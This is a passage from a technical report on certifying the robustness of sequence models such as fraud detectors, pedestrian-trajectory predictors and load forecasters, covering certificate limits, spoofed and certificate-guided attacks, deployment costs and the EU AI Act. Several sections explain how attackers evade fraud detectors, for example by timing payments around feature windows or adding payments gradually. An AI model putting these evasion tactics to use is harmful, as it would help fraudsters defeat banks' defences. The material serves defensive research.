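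The larger radius also certifies a different property, that the predicted path is on average at most 2 metres from the true path. A prediction can meet this limit and still contain the collisions that the attack aimed for. For vehicles, a shift of 1 metre at each of six positions has an L2 norm of 2.4 metres. The 2026 study of smoothed vehicle predictors left certificates to future work.

An attacker's changes may also be limited by a different norm from the one the certificate uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers present certificates, note that an L2 radius r over d numbers guarantees a radius of only r/√d when the attacker can shift every number by the same amount. For one person's 16 coordinates, an L2 radius of 0.73 metres becomes 0.18 metres per coordinate.

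The same arithmetic makes it hard to certify a forecast against changes to a whole neighbouring series. Suppose the verifier adds noise of 20 megawatts to each reading, and an attacker raises all 168 readings of the neighbouring series by 10 megawatts. The L2 norm of this change is about 130 megawatts, or 6.5 times the noise level. The median bound would depend on forecasts so extreme that only about one noisy copy in 20 billion produces them, and no verifier can sample that many copies.

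### Inserted events

A norm measures how far each number has moved, so it can only compare two histories of the same length whose entries correspond. Adding a payment breaks that correspondence. If the model accepts histories of any length, the distance between a history of 300 payments and one of 301 is undefined.

If the model reads a fixed number of recent payments, the distance is defined but can be misleading. Suppose it reads the last four amounts, €20, €500, €30 and €40, and the customer then spends €10. The model now reads €500, €30, €40 and €10. The four entries have changed by €480, −€470, €10 and −€30, an L2 distance of about €673. A certificate with a radius of €100 would not cover this €10 purchase, although it would cover a €100 change to any one amount.

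Edit counts solve this problem but measure other changes badly. Replacing a €10 payment with a €10,000 payment counts as one edit, while changing all 300 amounts by a cent counts as 300. A bank worried about both inserted payments and small errors in recorded amounts therefore needs two certificates, or one that covers both. Li and colleagues also list certificates for word substitutions in text, which might suit replaced merchant codes but would not cover appended payments.

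### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts within the certified set don't help an attacker. If no three added payments can turn a particular "fraud" decision into "honest", a fraudster can try any number of combinations of three and fail every time. But the fraudster can also move on to another customer or change the payment history gradually.

If a bank can certify its decisions for 90% of customers, a fraudster who tries 20 customers at random has an 88% chance of reaching at least one without a certificate. The decision for that customer may still be robust, but the fraudster needs only one customer whose decision is not. In experiments by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker targeted between 80 and 320 customers. At the same 90% rate, about 8 to 32 of them would have no certificate.

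Gradual change is harder to notice. If the bank computes a new certificate every week, each one takes the current history as its starting point. A fraudster could add three payments a week for four weeks, and every certificate against three added payments would be valid. But the history would then contain 12 payments chosen by the fraudster, and no certificate would cover the full change from the history before the attack. To cover it, the bank would have to certify against all the payments made since a date when it still trusted the account.

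Each certificate produced by smoothing also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, a bank that certifies a million decisions a day could issue up to 1,000 invalid certificates a day on average, and it would not know which ones were invalid.

A more useful guarantee for a bank might be that at least one of a fraudster's payments will raise an alarm. To prove this, a verifier would have to cover every series of payments the fraudster could make and account for how each payment changes the history used to score the next.

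### Feature code, sensors and trackers

A certificate for a predictor covers changes to its numerical inputs. In a fraud detector based on summary features, other software computes those inputs, and a small change to a payment can alter them greatly.

Carminati and colleagues' attacker used this when choosing the time of each payment. The attacker tried times just after one of the customer's earlier payments, and times just after that payment had dropped out of a window of one hour, one day, seven days or a month. Suppose the customer paid €3,000 at noon and the attacker wants to send €2,500. The hourly total would be €5,500 at 12:59 but €2,500 at 13:01. The two-minute delay changes the hourly total by €3,000, so a certificate that covers changes of up to €500 in that feature does not cover this attack.

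A verifier could instead include the feature code in the calculation. The attacker fully controls only the amount and the time, and the windowed counts and sums jump only when an earlier payment leaves a window. Customers in the study averaged about 18 payments a month, so with four windows there are at most 72 such jumps, and the verifier could bound the score separately in each interval between them. This looks feasible for one payment, but the number of cases multiplies with each additional payment. Li and colleagues describe a related approach by Chen and co-authors, who verified that certain detectors stay robust when an attacker changes any feature that is easy to change.

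In an automated car, the predictor's certificate applies to the positions that the tracking software reports. If cardboard beside a parked car shifts its detected box by half a metre at one moment, the change may fall within a certified radius of 0.73 metres. But the perception software might miss a pedestrian, detect one who does not exist or swap two people's tracks. The certificate does not cover these errors, because none of them is a small shift in position.

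Li and colleagues list certification methods for object detectors and for models that process point clouds, such as those from LiDAR. To protect the whole chain, engineers would have to limit how far false reflections can move a detected box, then limit the resulting error in the track, and the predictor's certified radius would have to be larger than that error. Each stage would probably loosen the bounds.

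Making a single component more robust can still help the whole system. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite research on camera-based control systems in which better perception models led to stronger safety proofs for the system as a whole. (ℓₚ is the general name for the family of norms that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity.)

### Certificates for wrong predictions

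A certified output can still be wrong, which matters especially in fraud detection. In the attack by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker made only payments that a surrogate model accepted. If the bank's own detector gives such a payment a very low risk score, the bank could validly certify the decision "honest" and still lose the money.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the vote. The smoothing formula gives it a certified radius of 0.67σ at every input, where σ is the noise level. Doubling the noise doubles the radius, so a developer who reported only the radius could make this useless classifier look as robust as they liked.

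Developers should therefore report certified accuracy as well as the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attack within the radius can push accuracy below this share.

The proof assumes that the correct answer stays the same within the radius. This assumption is reasonable for tiny errors in a meter reading but doubtful for large changes to a path, because a car that arrives at a bend too fast may really take a different route.

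Certified accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that labels every payment honest has a certified accuracy of 99.9%. A bank should therefore ask for certified accuracy on fraudulent and honest payments separately, with the radius or edit count for each.

### Spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can produce a wrong prediction with a strong certificate. Their Shadow Attack penalises changes to an image that look rough, shift the overall colour or affect red, green and blue differently, so it tends to produce smooth areas of light and shade. Unlike most attacks on images, it does not limit the norm of the change. The change can be hard to notice even when its norm is far larger than the certified radius.

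The method attacks a smoothed classifier by making 400 noisy copies of the image and adjusting the change to the image until most of the copies get the same wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The table shows the average certified radii.

| Images and noise level | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
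| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The claim by Ghiasi and colleagues that attacked images had larger radii on average holds for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. The researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

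They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of bound propagation. With certificates covering changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the attack produced a wrong label with a certificate for 46% of images on small networks and 50% on large ones. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives roughly 15%.) On natural images, the small networks produced a correct label with a certificate for 42%, and the large ones for 46%. A system that accepted any label that had a certificate would have accepted slightly more of the attacked images than of the natural ones.

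None of this disproves the certificates, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. Mangal and colleagues explain that if the model's prediction is certified for an input that someone may have altered, the attacker either failed to change the output or made a change larger than the certified radius. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the altered input lies within that radius of the original, the original also lies within that radius of the altered input, and the model must give both the same label.

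Cullen, Montague and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that the only reliable information is the absence of a certificate. This goes too far if the operator has good reason to rule out changes larger than the radius, for example because a second sensor would reveal them.

The experiments used only images, but large changes could also go unnoticed in other data. For example, adding 25 megawatts to every hourly reading in a week of demand around 500 megawatts leaves the daily pattern intact, yet the L2 norm of the change is 324 megawatts. A fraudster is even less restricted, since nobody compares the altered history with an original.

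### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. Suppose a model adds 1 to 100,000,000, subtracts 100,000,000 and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.5. In exact arithmetic the result is 1, so a verifier that ignored rounding would certify that the model raises an alarm. On the computer the result is 0, and the model does not raise one.

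Trained networks usually work with much smaller numbers, so rounding should matter mainly when a certificate passes by a tiny margin. But an attacker could look for such cases, and a dishonest supplier could choose weights that make the rounding errors large. A recurrent network can also amplify an early rounding error, just as it can amplify an early change to the input.

A careful verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and also allows for rounding in the deployed model. The deployed model must then use the number format the verifier assumed. Li and colleagues list rounding among the unsolved practical problems in certification. Cullen, Montague and colleagues note that in differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise, attention to real implementations led researchers to study rounding problems and floating-point attacks. They recommend shared,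 openly checked code, which would help users of certificates find such mistakes. It is unclear how often rounding invalidates certificates for sequence models.

### Certificates that help an attacker

An attacker can also use certificates to find smaller harmful changes, as *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows. If an input has a certified radius of 0.5, no step shorter than 0.5 can change its label, so the attack takes a slightly longer step and checks again. Once it finds a wrong label, it uses the certificate around the altered input to shrink the change. If that radius is 0.2, the attack can move almost 0.2 back towards the original and be certain to keep the wrong label.

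The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed image classifiers at σ = 0.5. The medians cover successful attacks only.

| Images | Success, certificate-guided | Success, PGD | Median change, certificate-guided | Median change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

The improvement on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is about 7% to 10%. The attack also took only about half a second per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 2.2 seconds for PGD. The larger difference on ImageNet is less certain, because PGD succeeded on more images and some of the extra images may have needed larger changes.

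Cullen, Liu and colleagues state that the attack does not break any individual certificate, since every harmful change it finds lies outside the certified radius. They propose releasing only the predicted class. Hiding the radius alone is not enough, because anyone who knows the noise level can calculate the radius from the vote shares. They leave testing this remedy to future work.

If a bank announced that a decision was certified against three added payments, a fraudster would know to try at least four. Keeping certificates secret should help against outsiders, and the bank would lose little by it, since customers see only whether a payment went through. Secrecy would do little against the attacker in these experiments, who can calculate gradients through the smoothed model and so could probably compute the certificates too.

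### The case for a limited guarantee

Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates can end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others soon break it, because certified accuracy holds against future attacks within the same limits. The malware defences that Rosenberg and colleagues tested had no such guarantee and did much worse once the attacker adapted.

But a certificate ends the cycle only for changes it can cover. The malware attack could insert up to 93 calls into a window of 140. To certify a 99% vote against 93 insertions, random deletion would have to remove more than 99% of calls, leaving about one of the original 140. An attacker can also get around a certificate for small changes by making large ones, as in the Shadow Attack.

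Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, and that methods developed for norm-bounded changes often extend to other kinds. Researchers have certified image classifiers against rotation by limiting the angle instead of the change in each pixel. Engineers might certify a vehicle predictor against limited changes in acceleration and steering, which would match realistic attacks better than a limit on changes in position. The minimum-requirement argument is convincing for sensors and meters, which make small errors even without an attacker, but weaker for payment histories.

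Certificates also let developers compare models without first agreeing on the best attack. Li and colleagues found that small and medium-sized models ranked in the same order by certified robustness as by robustness to strong attacks. The comparison can still be unfair, because low certified accuracy may mean only that the developer trained the model for a different verifier.

Requiring a proof can also lower measured performance. In August 2022, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, while the best models without certificates kept more than 65% accuracy under strong attacks. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy and certified robustness do not fundamentally conflict if inputs from different classes are far enough apart. Credit data may not meet this condition, since customers with very similar histories can differ in whether they repay.

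Cullen, Montague and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they object that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, and they warn of "security theatre". They support this prediction about users' behaviour mainly with an analogy to privacy guarantees. Their concern is a good reason to state a certificate's limits clearly, but it only weakly supports doing without one.

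How much a limited guarantee hinders an attacker depends on the attack. If a bank's certificate covers three added payments and the system ignores purchases under $10, a fraudster must make four purchases to exceed the certificate's limit, spending at least $40. That expense is a serious obstacle to stealing $50 but almost no obstacle to stealing $2,500. By contrast, a driver who must shift a car's path by more than a certified radius may have to leave the lane or brake abruptly enough to trigger other safety checks.

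## Putting a certified sequence model into use

A certificate is useful to a bank, carmaker or grid operator only if it covers changes that someone could actually make to the model's input. An organisation deploying a certified model therefore has to describe the attacker before it chooses a certificate.

### Choosing the changes to cover

The deployer can note who can alter each input field. A card thief can add payments to a history and choose their amounts, times and merchants, but cannot change the bank's old records. An applicant for credit can also add payments, and has months to do it. On the road, another driver controls one vehicle's positions, while tracking errors can affect every road user at once. Someone who tampers with an electricity meter controls one series of readings, but someone who breaks into the data connection may control every series.

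These attackers call for different certificates. Random deletion can certify a model against up to a certain number of added payments, and randomised smoothing suits small errors in position. If every meter is accurate to within 1%, the limit applies to each reading separately, so bound propagation with an L-infinity limit fits better, provided the network is small enough. No available certificate will cover some of the attacker's options, and the deployer needs other protections against those.

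The deployer should set the radius before finding out which radius the model can achieve, so that they don't choose one just because the model can meet it. They can often calculate the radius from physical limits. For example, if a tracker locates a pedestrian to within 0.1 metres, its errors over eight positions can have an L2 norm of up to 0.1 × √8, or about 0.28 metres. The 0.1-metre radius that Bahari and colleagues used would be too small for this tracker.

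In fraud detection, the cost of added purchases may not give a useful limit, since a thief who expects a large gain can afford many of them. A limit on attempts works better. Suppose most cardholders report a stolen card within two days, and the bank allows five payments a day before it asks for extra identification. Most thieves can then add no more than ten payments. To certify a 99% vote against ten additions to a 300-payment history, random deletion can leave only about 20 payments in each copy. If the bank allows only five payments in two days, each copy can keep nearly 40, which should make the model more accurate. The lower limit also gives the thief fewer chances to learn by trial and error, but it will annoy honest customers on busy days.

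### Measuring the cost on ordinary data

The accuracy lost to smoothing varied widely between trajectory predictors, so deployers have to measure it on their own data. Small test sets can make this measurement unreliable. In the credit-default competition, Zaytsev and colleagues scored each defended model on two halves of the test data. Without an attack, the strongest defence had a ROC AUC 0.011 higher than the single boosting model on one half and 0.008 lower on the other. The test sets held roughly 3,500 to 7,000 customers, about 4% of whom had defaulted, so half a set contained only about 70 to 140 defaulters, too few to measure such a small difference reliably.

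The competition ranked defences by the harmonic mean of their ROC AUC on clean and attacked data, which gives the two equal weight. A bank that rarely faces such attacks should compare costs instead. If it sees 1,000 ordinary frauds a month, averaging €500 each, and the certified model catches 780 of them where the original caught 800, the 20 extra misses cost €10,000 a month. The certified model is then worth using only if it prevents more than €10,000 a month in losses from adversarial payments. None of the studies described earlier measures how often criminals make such payments, so the bank would have to guess how much loss the model would prevent.

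### Certification before release and in use

Before release, the deployer can audit the model on recorded cases with known outcomes. If its predictions are both correct and certified for 620 of 1,000 cases, the share among all similar cases is probably between 59% and 65%. If only 50 of the cases are frauds and 31 of those are predicted correctly and certified, the share for fraud could be between about half and three quarters. The deployer therefore needs enough frauds in the audit, even when the total number of cases is large.

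An audit estimates how often the model will be robust, but protecting a particular customer or pedestrian requires a certificate for the input that has just arrived. The correct answer is not yet known, so this certificate can guarantee only that the output is stable. The median bounds of Bahari and colleagues can provide such a certificate, but *TrajRS* is suitable only for audits.

A live certificate can sometimes be computed after the decision. A bank that must answer a shop within a fraction of a second could approve a payment, then compute the certificate and check the card's next payment more carefully if certification fails. It could also save computing time by certifying only large payments. But a car has to act on each prediction almost immediately, so a late certificate would be little use.

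### 10,000 copies every 0.4 seconds

The main *TrajRS* experiment shows how demanding live smoothing could be. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each input and 20 predicted paths per copy, which makes 200,000 paths. Their data have a new position every 0.4 seconds. A car that repeated the calculation at every update would have to produce:

200,000 / 0.4 = 500,000 paths per second

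The predictor would have 40 microseconds per copy. A graphics processor can run many copies at once, so it would have 20 milliseconds for each batch of 500. But this is for one pedestrian. Ten would require 5 million paths per second, unless the predictor handles them all together. The car also needs time to plan and brake, and *TrajRS* has to group the 200,000 paths before it chooses which to return. A grouping method that compared every pair would need about 20 billion comparisons.

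The table shows what a deployer loses by using fewer copies. The last column is for the case where all the copies agree, as in the earlier calculation at 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Paths per second for one pedestrian | Time per copy | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 4 ms | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.4 ms | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.04 ms | 3.20σ |

Using 100 noisy copies of the input instead of 10,000 cuts computation by 99% but reduces the largest certifiable radius by only about half. In Bahari and colleagues' tests, EqMotion processed 100 copies in 0.10 seconds, well within the 0.4 seconds available.

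A car would also issue so many certificates that some would probably be wrong. At 2.5 certificates per second, 99.9% confidence allows an average of up to nine invalid certificates an hour for each pedestrian. To allow only one in 1,000 hours, the chance of error per certificate must be about one in 9 million. When all 10,000 copies agree, this stricter limit lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.20σ to about 2.95σ.

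### When certification fails

The *TrajRS* algorithm returns "cannot certify" when it cannot establish that more than half of the noisy copies give safe predictions, or when the path it has chosen is too far from the true one. Any system that certifies live decisions needs a rule for what to do when certification fails.

A bank could send uncertified decisions to its staff, but there may be far too many to review. If 10% of a million daily decisions have no certificate, staff would have 100,000 to review. At the bank that Carminati and colleagues studied, staff could inspect about 1% of transactions, which here would be 10,000. The bank could start with the largest payments. Review will help most if staff can learn something the model doesn't know, for instance by phoning the customer, because an attacker may have made the payment history look normal.

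Declining every uncertified payment would be unfair to many honest customers. The deletion rate that certifies against ten additions would leave only one or two payments in each copy of a 20-payment history. The model would often have too little information to reach a clear vote, so new customers would probably be declined most often.

A car can respond to an uncertified prediction by driving more cautiously. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s and cannot certify its prediction for a pedestrian near the kerb. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s² for two seconds, its speed falls to 8 m/s, which shortens the distance it would need for a firm stop at 6 m/s² from 8.3 to 5.3 metres.

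An attacker might also try to trigger the fallback. A driver who cannot change the certified prediction might still make certification fail. If the car responds with an emergency stop, the driver achieves the same result as with a fake lane change. A gradual response limits this harm. The deployer should test attacks on the fallback, since a certificate for the prediction does not cover them.

### Retraining and monitoring

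Retraining changes the model's weights, so the old certificates no longer apply and the deployer has to repeat the audit. Changes to the feature code, tracking software or number format can also invalidate the results. The deployer should keep one fixed set of test cases to compare successive versions, and add a set of recent cases that reflects current behaviour. After each retraining, the deployer should also attack some certified inputs again, within the stated limits.

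Between audits, the deployer can track the share of live decisions that fail certification. A sudden rise could come from an attack, a faulty sensor or a change in ordinary behaviour. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates robustness to attacks from robustness to natural changes, such as a shift in the data a model receives. A certificate covers small changes from either cause, but it does not guarantee that a model trained on last year's customers will be accurate for this year's.

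### Simpler models, filters and secrecy

A deployer may get more protection from a simpler model than from a certificate. One model in the credit-default competition used only features that the permitted attacks could not alter. Its output cannot change under those attacks, however many transactions the attacker replaces, so it needs no separate certificate. Without an attack, it was less accurate than the single boosting model, with a ROC AUC about 0.05 lower on one half of the test data and about 0.10 lower on the other. This approach may suit credit scoring, where applicants can prepare for so long that a limit on added payments is hard to justify.

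Input filtering did well in the same competition, but it complicates certification. An attacker's payments might cause the filter to discard honest payments, so a certificate for the model alone would not cover the whole system. The deployer can solve this by certifying the filter and the model together, as Bahari and colleagues did with their denoiser.

Keeping the model secret takes little effort, but secrecy fails once a model leaks, for example through an employee or a supplier. Defenders in the competition needed about two weeks to make a model significantly more robust, which is about as long as an attacker would need to compromise a leaked one. A bank that starts building a replacement only after a leak may therefore finish too late, so it should have one ready. The replacement should preferably be a different type of model, since attacks may transfer between similar ones.

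It makes sense to use both certification and secrecy, because a certificate remains valid after a leak and secrecy can hinder attacks that are too large for the certificate to cover.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, covers whether the organisation has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. On this reading, test reports can serve as evidence of compliance. A mathematical certificate could strengthen that evidence, but the Act does not appear to require one. The Act uses the word "certificate" for a document that an approved body issues after assessing a product, not for a proof of robustness.

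It is still unclear how much robustness is enough. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the EU AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and intended their analysis to inform technical standards and benchmarks. Those standards are late, which is one reason the European Union postponed the Act's high-risk requirements in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act's core requirements did not change.

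The table shows how the Act treats the main uses of sequence models discussed here.

| Use | Treatment | High-risk requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | High-risk under Annex III, point 5(b) | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring entry | Not under that entry |
| Forecasting electricity demand | High-risk if the forecaster is a safety component of the supply | 2 December 2027 |
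| Predicting movement for an automated vehicle | Mainly under separate vehicle law | No direct date |

The Bank of Finland summarises the fraud exception as covering systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". According to a legal summary on Mondaq, fraud detection must be the system's main intended purpose. A bank that uses one transaction model for both fraud and credit decisions therefore probably cannot rely on the exception for the credit decisions. This interpretation is not final, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

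Whether a load forecaster is high-risk depends largely on how the operator uses the forecast. Under the Omnibus, a system that serves only to improve performance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A forecaster that only helps a supplier buy cheaper power would probably not be high-risk, but one that helps prevent dangerous blackouts might be.

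Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to AI safety components covered by EU vehicle-safety law. Instead, *Article 109*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules for these components. The Omnibus made this duty apply from 27 July 2026, but the duty will affect carmakers only through the vehicle rules.

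A further exemption covers credit models that a bank puts into use before 2 December 2027. The high-risk requirements apply to these models only if the bank significantly changes their design after that date. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The rule might discourage a bank from adding a certificate later, because turning an existing model into a smoothed one could count as a significant change. Routine retraining may not count as one, but the Omnibus does not settle the question.

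### Standards and supervisory guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It lists randomised smoothing and formal verification among the ways to reduce evasion attacks, but it is voluntary and requires neither.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, relates more directly to certificates. It sets out how to assess the robustness of neural networks using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. An organisation can follow it when it chooses to produce a proof, but the standard is binding only if a law or contract requires it.

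ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it are expected to use evidence from an AI component's design, testing and use to support the claim that it is safe enough. A certificate for a trajectory predictor is not compulsory, but it could be part of that evidence, alongside tests of the sensors and the planner.

Bank supervisors have treated the problem as one of model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for banks to have models validated independently of their developers and to monitor them in use. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out similar principles in its 2023 statement SS1/23. Neither document required a model to have a robustness certificate before use. Such guidance gets revised, so a bank should check which version is in force before designing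 its tests.
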